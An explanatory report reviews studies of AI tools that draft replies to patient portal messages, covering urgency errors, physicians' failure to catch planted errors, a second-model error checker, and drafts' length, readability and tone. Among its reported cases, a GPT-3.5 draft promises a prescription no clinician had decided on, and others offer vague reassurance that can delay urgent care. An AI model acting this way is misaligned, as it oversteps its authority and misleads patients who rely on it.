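Drafts can also focus too much on visits. Some physicians in UC San Diego's pilot complained of this, whereas GPT-4's drafts in the oncology simulation recommended visits too rarely. The two systems used different prompts and answered different kinds of patients, and a prompt can change how readily a model refers someone. Bernstein and colleagues, for example, told their chatbot to send the patient to an ophthalmologist whenever it was not highly confident.

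General advice to see a doctor can overstate the urgency of one patient's problem and understate that of another's. *A Qualitative Evaluation of ChatGPT4 and PaLM2’s Response to Patient’s Questions*, which compared two models with eye specialists, found that the models' answers tended to end with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. Such advice could lead someone with a minor complaint to book an unnecessary visit, and it doesn't tell someone with a blood clot that she needs to be seen that day.

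Making a model more cautious mostly replaces false reassurance with unnecessary urgency. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 messages are urgent. One version of a drafting tool recommends a same-day visit for 14 of those 20 patients and for 49 of the other 980. A more cautious version recommends one for 18 of the 20, but also for 196 of the others. Four more patients avoid a dangerous delay, but 147 more are told to come in the same day unnecessarily, and a clinic without that many free appointments might have to make urgent patients wait. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling urgent messages from routine ones, which takes better judgement or more information.

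### Do the 2023 error rates apply to 2026 models?

Models' medical judgement has improved a great deal since GPT-4. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. In eye medicine, CRSToday Europe (2026) reports that some new models beat the top human scores on a specialist exam but still have limitations that could make them unsafe in clinical use.

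*Large Language Models Triage of Retina Patient Emergency Telephone Calls* (2026), a pilot study, found that chatbots varied in how accurately they judged urgency, but that ChatGPT and Claude did no worse than humans.

The 7.1% figure from the oncology simulation is therefore probably too high for a current model given the same cases. In the fever example, the message and the chart summary contain all the necessary information, and a strong 2026 model would very likely put the emergency instruction first.

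But in Microsoft's test, the AI system could ask questions and order tests. A drafting tool has to reply from one message and a preselected part of the chart. If the patient with the sore calf does not mention her knee replacement and that part of the chart omits it, better reasoning can only partly make up for the gap. The model could still list surgery among the causes of a clot and tell her to come in if she has had any, but it would be guessing at a fact that is in her chart. And if the draft gives an explanation where a clinician would have asked a question, a habit that Preum describes, the surgery never comes up.

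The most direct evidence on current drafts comes from the Mayo Clinic. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems that the hospital ran itself, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the hospital's systems, a separate model first searched the patient's Epic record and the radiation department's own database for relevant details. The researchers chose 51 messages from early 2026 that needed clinical judgement, and six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing where they came from:

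| | Epic | GPT-4.1 system | Gemini 2.5 Pro system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing needed (1 to 4, lower is better) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought about 70% of the drafts from the hospital's two systems needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. Epic's drafts became less complete as the messages got harder, while the completeness of the hospital systems' drafts barely changed.

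Some reviewers wrote that Epic's drafts acknowledged and reassured the patient without giving clear guidance or much information about the patient's own case. Cao and colleagues suggest that the drafts may be deliberately cautious, to avoid advice that the available information could not support. A worried patient may take the comforting tone of such a draft as an answer, even though the draft contains no false statement. If her problem is urgent, vague reassurance can delay her care as much as a wrong fact would.

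The fuller charts are a plausible explanation for the difference, but the hospital's systems also had different models and looser prompts, and the study could not separate these causes. The reviewers did not rate clinicians' replies, so the study also does not show that the new drafts are better than those. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Mayo system using GPT-4o did about as well as the care team overall, but that the human replies tended to score higher for completeness and correctness.

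Access to the chart did not prevent every error either. For one man with prostate cancer, all three systems recommended repeating his PSA test (a blood test that can show the cancer returning) every six months, a common kind of schedule but the wrong one for him. The Gemini system also mentioned a medication that was not in a patient's chart and told someone to fast before a PSA test. Cao and colleagues took these errors from reviewers' comments rather than counting them systematically, so their study gives no 2026 figure to compare with the 7.1%.

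Recent studies have measured how often public chatbots give unsafe answers, though answering questions is a different task from drafting messages to patients. In *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, the share of potentially unsafe answers about a diabetic eye disease ranged from 6% to 14% across six chatbots. In *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability*, the range was 5.2% to 8.6% across five chatbots answering questions about a painful bladder condition. *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* found that 11 of 210 answers failed its safety test, even though the prompt stressed safety.

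These percentages are similar to the 2023 figure, but they do not show that models have not improved, because "unsafe" covers more than severe harm and the chatbots were answering general questions without a patient's chart. The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The first two studies still found answers that delayed a referral or the investigation of warning signs, and most of the failures in the hip-fracture study involved omitting a safety limit or not tailoring it to the patient.

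As serious errors become rarer, small studies are also less likely to find them. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which tested answers about vision loss caused by brain disease, warns that 30 answers per model may be too few to reveal a rare but serious mistake. By a statistical rule of thumb, if reviewers find no dangerous drafts among 30, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no dangerous ones. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about eight dangerous drafts a day at Emory if the system drafted replies to all 8,000 requests for medical advice that Emory receives each day.

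## Whether clinicians catch errors before sending

Clinicians who review AI drafts are supposed to stop dangerous ones from reaching patients. In the best-known test of this safeguard, most physicians missed serious errors. Studies of live use show that clinicians change much of the AI's text, but they mainly measure the amount of editing, which is a poor measure of whether the errors were removed.

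### The MedStar and Georgetown simulation

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area. The physicians worked at 13 sites, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts before "sending" them.

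Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

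At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each draft unchanged.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians still called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one message containing an error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one.

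### Why reviewers miss errors

Some errors are hard to see because the draft contains nothing false. Suppose a father writes that his eight-year-old daughter has been vomiting since last night, is drinking constantly and seems very tired. The draft says that a stomach virus is going around, recommends rest and small sips of fluid, and asks him to call if she is no better in two days. This is reasonable advice for a stomach virus. To catch the error, the physician has to set the draft aside and consider what else could make a child vomit and drink constantly. The physician would then suspect diabetes and tell the father to take his daughter to the emergency department.

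*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also suggests that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing. This cannot fully explain why errors get through, because at least 13 physicians also missed the misspelled medication, which was visible on the screen.

Automation bias can affect even specialists looking at evidence they know well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure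 fell from 80% to 20%.

Most of the AI drafts that clinicians see are acceptable, so their experience resembles those first ten mammograms but lasts longer. Biro and colleagues suspect that even within their 18 messages, the good drafts made physicians less vigilant about the bad ones. A well-written paragraph may also be more persuasive than a bare category on a mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text worsens automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

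Checking a draft also takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A clinician can spot a wrong name in a greeting at a glance, but to verify that a sore calf is harmless, she has to open the chart, look for recent operations and perhaps call the patient while other messages wait. Medical Economics lists burnout, workload and functional fixedness among the possible reasons errors were missed in the simulation. Functional fixedness here means failing to consider another diagnosis once the draft has offered a plausible one.

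Reviewers also knowingly leave in advice they would not have given. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital who answered questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing drafts from GPT-4o. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Others described doing the same. A doctor editing a draft can settle for checking that its advice is acceptable, without deciding what the patient should do, as they would have to when writing from scratch. This may partly explain why the oncologists studied by Chen and colleagues stayed so close to GPT-4's drafts.

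Human review works much better in some other settings. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor checking a dictated note can compare it with her memory of what she said, while a doctor checking a drafted reply to a patient has something to compare it with only if she has already worked out her own answer.

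### How much the simulation proves

The simulation was small. If 15 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. Even at the low end, most would miss it, but the study included only four errors, and others might have been easier or harder to catch.

The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of them. A family doctor who knew that the vomiting child's brother had diabetes might have suspected diabetes in the child at once. The physicians may also have read more carefully because researchers were watching, or less carefully because no real patient could be harmed.

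Errors were also common in the simulation, appearing in four of 18 drafts. If dangerous drafts are much rarer in live use, the vigilance decrement could lead clinicians to miss a larger share of them. The simulation cannot measure that effect because every physician saw the same mix of drafts.

A more serious limitation is the apparent lack of a comparison group. Medical Economics and PcMED Project mention no physicians who answered the same messages without drafts. Many of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might also have suspected a stomach bug without a draft. In that case the draft failed to help them, but it did not cause the mistake. The medication typo is different, because a physician writing her own reply would have had no faulty text to copy.

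Sharma and colleagues did include an unaided group, and their results favour the drafts. They collected 144 common questions that patients had asked a chatbot about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced:

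| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 24% | 35% |

The answers based on drafts also scored significantly higher for accuracy and completeness. The doctors' own answers averaged only about 90 characters, and some were unsafe because they were so short. One told a patient that they did not need complete bed rest after eye surgery and could resume daily activities, but did not mention anything to avoid.

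These results are good evidence that a draft can be safer than a hurried human reply, but weaker evidence of how well doctors review drafts. The doctors who edited directly left 76% of the drafts unchanged, so the quality of their answers came mostly from the model. They did catch some mistakes, including a statement that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery and a recommendation of six hours without food, which is longer than patients need under local anaesthetic. But Sharma and colleagues did not plant errors or count those the doctors overlooked. The questions were also general, and a model can answer "Can I swim after surgery?" safely without being able to recognise an emergency.

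### What clinicians change in live use

Clinicians seem to edit drafts more in real clinics than physicians did in either simulation. Guo and colleagues report that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed edits before sending. The review by Hu and colleagues cites a study by Afshar and colleagues at UW Health, where clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits.

The 2.6% figure is less reassuring if it is a share of all drafts, including those that clinicians ignored. Clinicians at UW Health used about 17.5% of drafts in any form, so about one in seven of the drafts they used would have gone out more or less as the AI wrote them.

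In the Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians changed fairly little of the drafts they used. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86% of its words.

Poursoltan and colleagues (2026) examined how physicians changed AI-written messages and how much time the changes took. According to Xi's (2026) summary of the results, *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients were associated with*, messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because physicians made them so often. Correcting an appointment date is useful but has little to do with whether a symptom is urgent. Giving the AI better access to the clinic's calendar might remove many of these edits without making the medical advice any safer.

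Physicians can edit a draft and still leave an error in it. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, at least 13 physicians missed each error, and at most nine sent that draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

Most edits have purposes other than correcting errors. Sharma and colleagues sorted their doctors' changes into 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and nine rewordings, so corrections made up only about a fifth of the total. The doctors nearly always deleted closing advice to consult a doctor, which they found redundant. That was probably harmless in answers about cataract surgery, but in another message, deleting such advice could remove the only sentence that tells the patient to seek help.

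A good draft needs few changes, so light editing does not necessarily mean that the clinician reviewed it poorly. To measure how well review works, researchers would have to identify the errors in a sample of drafts from actual clinical use, then check which remained in the messages clinicians sent.

### Training and shorter drafts

Many clinicians feel unprepared to check AI-written text. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes findings from KLAS, a health-technology research firm, on 12 organisations that use Epic. Fewer than 25% of the clinicians who had adopted AI tools agreed that they had received adequate training in managing AI-generated content. Pennic summarises this as 75% of clinicians being left without guidance, which overstates the finding because some may have had training they thought inadequate. The survey covered AI tools of every kind, and the physicians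 in it mostly used AI to write visit notes.

Training may have limited effect. In the mammogram experiment, long experience reduced automation bias but did not remove it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, which matters for messaging because nurses and other staff handle many drafts. It also reports that explaining an AI's answer to people does not reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

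A more promising approach might be to teach clinicians to read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before looking at the draft. They would then have their own answer to compare with the AI's, like the doctor checking her dictation. Neither simulation tested this. The routine would also take up some of the time that drafts are supposed to save, and it is harder to follow on the usual screen, which shows the draft next to the message.

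Shorter drafts would give reviewers less to check. Burdick told Dartmouth that physicians report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages, while longer drafts can include incorrect information. One ophthalmologist in Sharma and colleagues' study called the AI answers a "maze of information" and said it was hard to decide what to add and where. Sharma and colleagues suggest two-sentence drafts by default, with more detail available if the doctor wants it. Dartmouth researchers have also developed a way to estimate how much editing drafts will need (*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, 2026), which could help hospitals choose models whose drafts need less work.

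A physician can easily find the main recommendation in a two-sentence draft. She can question "This sounds like a stomach virus. Give her small sips of fluid and call us if she isn't better in two days" more quickly than the same advice spread over three paragraphs. But she still has to think of diabetes as another possible cause, because the draft doesn't mention it.

### Checking drafts with a second model

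Another proposal is to have software look for errors before the clinician reads the draft. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, describe such a system, built at Stanford by a different team from the one behind the oncology simulation. They call it Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking, or RAEC. It uses an archive of 146,681 exchanges from Stanford's patient portal, each with the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's reply. RAEC checks a new draft as follows:

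1. It finds similar messages from the past. A program converts the patient's message into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. RAEC narrows the archive by physician, department and specialty, then ranks the remaining messages by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are the vectors of the new and old messages. The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the messages. RAEC keeps up to five of them, with the replies that clinicians sent.
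2. It looks for an error. A language model receives the patient's message, the draft, the available information from the record and the past exchanges. It decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
3. It classifies the error. If the model has found one, it receives a full list of error types and chooses those that apply, with a confidence score and a justification for each.

If a clinic had told earlier patients with swollen calves to come in the same day, RAEC could compare those replies with a draft that recommends ice. But if the clinic's staff had often overlooked possible clots, the same mistake in a draft would look normal compared with their past replies.

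Physicians and researchers came up with the first 37 error types on the list. OpenAI's o3-mini model then applied the list to 1,000 real exchanges and proposed 13 more. A physician reviewed and reorganised the results, and the final taxonomy has 59 error types in five domains.

To test RAEC, a physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts. The researchers compared these labels with RAEC's and with those of a basic version that did not see past exchanges:

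| Domain of error | Basic version | RAEC | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Communication quality and readability | 37 | 32 | 16 |
| Privacy and security | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Bias and stigmatisation | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Accessibility | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drafts with at least one error | 43 | 36 | 57 |

The physician found errors in 57 drafts and RAEC flagged only 36 drafts, so at least 21 that the physician considered faulty got no warning. For specific error types, RAEC found 59 of the physician's 102 labels, or 58%. It also applied 75 labels that the physician had not, so only 44% of its labels matched the physician's. Seeing how clinicians had answered similar messages helped RAEC. The basic version, which did not see those answers, found 29% of the physician's labels, and 23% of its own labels matched.

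The researchers deliberately drew half the sample from drafts that an automated check had flagged, and they relied on one physician's judgement, so the 57 faulty drafts do not mean that 57% of Stanford's drafts contain errors. The sampling probably also makes RAEC look better at finding errors than it would be in daily use, because unflagged drafts, where missed errors would be, make up a larger share of ordinary messages.

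RAEC was weakest on local workflow, such as which requests a particular clinic handles by phone. Staff often know these routines but have never written them down. RAEC also tended to call clear instructions ambiguous or contradictory. A nurse who finds that more than half of the warnings are unfounded may start to dismiss them, and someone would then have to review RAEC's warnings as well.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also ran RAEC on 1,570 drafts from live use. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians started from and 0.69 among those they discarded. The drafts they used were less likely to contain a wrong name, another patient's data or an incomplete answer. This is some of the best evidence that clinicians screen drafts in practice.

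But a few kinds of error were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including failing to direct a patient to more urgent care and leaving out instructions on what to do if the patient got worse. The differences were about one percentage point or less, and with only 36 errors among the used drafts, each difference could reflect just one or two messages. The clinicians may also have fixed some of the errors before sending. Still, based on the psychology of review, we would expect clinicians to reject drafts with visible faults more readily than drafts that leave out something important, and the pattern is consistent with that.

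## Long, unclear or ill-fitting messages

A medically accurate AI draft can still be a poor message. Suppose a man asks whether he needs to fast before tomorrow's blood test. The draft may be too long, with three paragraphs about cholesterol before the answer that he can eat breakfast. It may be too hard for him to read. It may explain how to fast without saying whether he has to. Or its tone may be wrong, with praise for his commitment to his health when he has already asked twice and is annoyed. Researchers have studied all four faults, mostly by asking clinicians for their opinions.

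### Length

Hu and colleagues report that AI replies were longer than human ones in every study that compared lengths. The ratio ranged from about 1.4 to one at NYU Langone (91 words against 65) to about five to one in the oncology simulation by Chen and colleagues.

Small and colleagues ran the NYU Langone comparison in late 2023 with messages from three internal medicine practices. Epic's tool, using GPT-4 and the vendor's standard prompts, wrote drafts in the background before clinicians could see them. Sixteen primary care physicians then rated drafts 175 times and human replies 169 times. The drafts scored significantly higher for communication, averaging 3.70 on a five-point scale against 3.38 for the human replies. Scores for information were about equal.

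Among messages with low communication scores, the physicians called 13 of the 27 AI drafts too wordy, compared with 7 of the 40 human replies. They objected to the tone of 3 of these drafts and 18 of these replies.

The difference in average length fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), partly because the human replies varied so much in length (standard deviation 63 words, versus 32 for the drafts). Clinicians seem to have sent some patients one line and others several paragraphs, while the tool drafted a medium-length paragraph for most patients, whatever they had asked.

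A longer reply is not always worse. Some patients prefer longer AI messages, and among replies that the physicians scored low for information, they called 24 of 39 human replies incomplete, compared with 11 of 33 AI drafts. Length does harm when it hides an instruction. In the example of the woman with a fever during chemotherapy, the draft put the emergency warning after advice on rest and fluids. Reviewers may not fix this, since the oncologists in the simulation cut GPT-4's drafts by only nine words on average.

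### Reading difficulty

Small and colleagues also measured the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Please continue your medication and monitor for any exacerbation of your symptoms" has 12 words and 25 syllables, which gives it a reading level of grade 13.7, or college level. "Keep taking your pills. Call us if you feel worse" is below first-grade level.

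The drafts had an average reading level of grade 8.1, compared with 6.5 for the human replies. They also used a wider range of words, scoring 125 on a measure of lexical diversity, compared with 95 for the human replies. Most adults can manage an eighth-grade text, but *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* cites an estimate that 36% of US adults have limited health literacy, meaning they struggle to understand and use medical information.

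The lower grade level of the human replies is weak evidence that patients would find them clearer, because the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. "Hold your statin tonight" scores below fourth grade, yet a patient could easily take "hold" to mean "keep taking" when the clinician means "skip". The physicians at NYU Langone complained of jargon in the human replies and of unnecessary information in the AI drafts.

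### Answers that miss the question

Lee and colleagues analysed 201 drafts from Ohio State's pilot. Two physicians read the drafts beside the patients' messages and marked strengths and limitations in five areas of a standard framework for medical communication. A draft could have both in the same area. For the 139 drafts that answered general messages, the results were:

| Area | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a limitation |
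|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Gathering information | 30.2% | 37.4% |
| Delivering information | 27.3% | 40.3% |
| Moving to next steps | 33.8% | 18.7% |
| Responding to emotion | 5.7% | 7.2% |

The tool was better at being polite than at answering patients' questions. Of the 56 general drafts with a limitation in delivering information, 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know and 11 were wrong. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information relevant to donating blood. Of the same 56 drafts, 21 described the clinic's procedures incorrectly, which could send a patient to the wrong desk or leave them waiting for a call nobody planned to make. Some drafts had more than one of these faults.

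Drafts about paperwork, medications and test results did worse at delivering information. Of these 62 drafts, 33 (53.2%) had a limitation in this area and only five had a strength.

The two reviewers would still have used at least part of 56.5% of the general drafts on average. A clinician may reasonably keep a draft's polite opening and write the rest, so a high utilisation rate does not mean the drafts are good. Two of the six physicians in the pilot left early, and the others voted unanimously against adopting the tool because checking and editing the drafts added to their mental effort.

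The pilot's model, GPT-3.5, was already old by then and had access to little of the chart. The Mayo Clinic's 2026 systems, which searched the full record, produced drafts that clinicians rated much more complete, so at least some of this misfit can be fixed. The pilot's reviewers could not open the chart, so they may have missed drafts that answered the question as written but did not account for something in the patient's history.

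### Measuring the misfit

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the 2026 Dartmouth study, gives a way to put a number on how far a draft is from what a clinician wanted to write. With the help of primary care doctors and nurses, the researchers first identified eight themes in clinicians' replies:

- empathy
- questions about symptoms
- questions about medication
- medical assessment, such as explaining a test result
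- medical planning, such as saying that the patient needs a test
- logistics, such as clinic policy or scheduling
- coordination of care, such as promising to get in touch when results arrive
- contingency plans for what to do if things get worse.

They then compared each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message. A small language model went through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for text in the draft that the clinician could have kept. Each sentence it found counts as a match. Each sentence with no counterpart is text the clinician would have to add, and whatever remains in the draft is text to delete. This gives two scores:

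precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + additions)

Low precision means a lot to delete, and low recall means a lot to add. The edit-F1 score combines them:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the man with the blood test, the clinician would have written four sentences: a greeting, permission to eat, the lab's opening time, and a question about supplements. The draft has eight sentences, and only the greeting and the permission to eat match. Precision is 2/8 (0.25), recall is 2/4 (0.5), and edit-F1 is 0.33.

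The researchers tested three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Without any adaptation, on 300 real messages, these models averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26:

2 × 0.07 × 0.26 / (0.07 + 0.26) = 0.0364 / 0.33 ≈ 0.11

The paper reports 0.10 because it averages the models' separate scores. A clinician would have to delete about 93% of such a draft and then write about 74% of the reply themselves.

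Larger models did better. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested them only on 100 partly synthetic messages, with two prompts each. The table shows each model's better result:

| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, unadapted (average) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
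| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The last row comes from 40 messages that three clinicians each answered. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. The best models' drafts were therefore about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's would have been, though with more surplus text. This makes a low score much weaker evidence of a poor draft. Two good replies can differ in nearly every sentence, and a missing pleasantry lowers edit-F1 as much as a missing instruction to go to hospital.

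The researchers interpreted the top scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing. This estimate assumes that adding a sentence takes as much work as deleting one, and that clinicians will add anything missing from the draft that they would have written themselves, which they often did not do in simulations.

The researchers tested the AI drafts offline, on sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages, and the hospital did not allow the models to handle live ones. Dartmouth's news article about the study makes it sound like a test of AI in daily use, because it describes a portal that uses AI to draft physicians' replies and says the team analysed 146,000 conversations. About 144,000 of those were training data. According to the paper, the team tested GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released for others to run, not ChatGPT as the article says. Burdick's remark in the article that better drafts could save a clinician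 an hour or two a day is a guess, since the study evaluated the text of the drafts and did not measure time.

### Questions the drafts leave out

On average across the three test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the unadapted small models did so in 2% of their drafts. The models more often offered a medical assessment (89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies) and a medical plan (82%, compared with 19%).

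The 36% figure overstates how often clinicians' replies usually include a symptom question. For two of the sets, the researchers paid clinicians to write the reply they would send if they had unlimited time, with a separate box for each theme. Those replies included a symptom question in 79% of cases in one set and 23% in the other. In the third set, which contained replies clinicians had actually sent through the portal, the figure was 5%. Busy clinicians also leave questions out, although some may phone the patient instead.

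A reply that leaves out a necessary question can be more dangerous than one that is too long. If a woman writes about a sore calf and the reply explains muscle strain without asking about surgery, she has no reason to write again, because her question seems settled.

Asking questions takes time, and an urgent patient should not wait for a second exchange. One clinician in the Dartmouth study handled this well when a patient wrote about feeling weak and struggling with everyday activities. The clinician asked seven questions, told the patient to book an urgent evaluation, and said to call 911 if the symptoms suddenly worsened. A model that has learned only to ask more questions would include the questions but omit the advice about urgent care.

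Poor questions are also common. Lee and colleagues recorded limitations in how drafts gathered information, including questions about a side issue and questions that the patient's message had made unnecessary. A patient who has described her symptoms carefully and is then asked to describe them may conclude that nobody read her message.

### Angry and distressed patients

Drafts usually do well on tone when the patient's message is routine. *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues, 2024) tested harder cases, using 50 messages from UC San Diego's 2020 records that a computer program had scored as negative. GPT-3.5 answered each message twice without the patient's chart, first with no added prompt and then with a short one telling it to answer as the patient's physician, be concise and not mention being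 an AI.

Without the prompt, the AI replies averaged 119 words, compared with 42 for the care team's. They often told patients to consult a healthcare provider, even though the replies were meant to come from the patient's own clinic. The prompt mostly made them sound as if they came from the clinic, but many were still generic, and a few could have made matters worse.

One patient was angry that a doctor had not refilled an antidepressant and threatened to complain to the authorities. With the prompt, the model apologised and encouraged the patient to file a complaint. Patients have a right to complain, but this one mainly needed the medication, and the care team opened a refill request the same day. In another case, the model told an angry patient that it would prescribe a diuretic, although no clinician had decided to do so. The staff member who actually replied had passed the request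 to a doctor.

In the most troubling exchange, a man with 23 years of severe pain wrote that it was a miracle he had not killed himself. Without the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave a bland reply that included the number of a suicide prevention line. With the prompt, it replied more warmly and asked him to book an appointment as soon as possible, but the request for concision had removed the number, the most important part of the first reply. The human reply was also flawed. Its writer disputed the man's description of himself as terminally ill and urged him to see the glass as half full, which Baxter and colleagues thought could seem dismissive.

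*Insecure messaging* asked clinicians how they would respond to problem messages, and they disagreed about whether to phone an angry patient or write back. At UC San Diego, the care team often arranged a call or visit instead of replying. A drafting tool always produces text, and a tired clinician who sees a polite draft may be less likely to call.

### What prompts and training can fix

Supporters of the tools can fairly say that poor instructions cause many of these faults. Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, told GPT-3.5 to keep replies preferably under 150 characters, or roughly 25 words. They also told it to ask follow-up questions when it lacked information and to tell patients with urgent problems to come in. Forty-nine clinicians rated ten of its replies and ten by doctors. They scored the AI's replies higher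 for readability (4.50 against 4.13 out of 5) and empathy (3.57 against 3.07), with no significant difference in relevance or accuracy.

So even an old model could write briefly and clearly when prompted to. But the AI and the doctors answered different messages, which could explain part of the gap. The prompt also stated how urgent each message was. In a clinic, a person or a system would have to determine that first, and misjudged urgency has been the most dangerous error in AI drafts.

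Other results are mixed. Hu and colleagues cite a plastic surgery study in which prompting made chatbots' answers more readable. They also report that a revised prompt at UW Health reduced negative feedback but did not increase use of the drafts. In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, the letters averaged 244 words before rewriting and 348 after, and four of five readability scores did not change significantly.

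The Dartmouth researchers tried several ways of adapting their small models. In one, they put the eight themes in the prompt. In another, they trained the models on the 144,000 real exchanges. In a third, which they call TADPOLE, they took models already trained on those exchanges and used pairs of replies, one enriched with a theme and the other stripped of it, to train them to prefer the enriched reply.

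| | Precision | Recall | Replies with symptom questions | Replies with contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.07 | 0.26 | 2% | 18% |
| Themes in the prompt | 0.06 | 0.30 | 26% | 18% |
| Trained on real replies | 0.15 | 0.16 | 2% | 2% |
| TADPOLE | 0.13 | 0.18 | 29% | 25% |
| Clinicians | – | – | 36% | 22% |

(Precision and recall are for the 300 real messages with replies by paid nurses. The other columns average all three test sets.)

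The prompt produced more questions but did not reduce surplus text. Training on real replies roughly doubled precision, but recall fell and contingency plans almost disappeared, probably because the models learned from hurried clinicians, who included a contingency plan in only 3% of their replies. TADPOLE restored the questions and plans while keeping most of the gain in precision. The best TADPOLE model scored 0.25 on the partly synthetic messages, about the same as Gemini.

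A hospital that wants shorter drafts therefore has to check what they leave out. Current models probably follow instructions to shorten drafts more reliably than these models did, but someone still has to decide which sentences a patient needs.

### What patients understand

Very little is known about whether patients understand AI-drafted messages. Of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 21 relied on clinical experts. In the few that included patients or other laypeople, the questions were mostly about tone, preference or whether a human had written the text. None of these studies involved patients who had received AI-drafted replies in a live pilot, so they could not show whether such patients took the right medication or came in on the right day.

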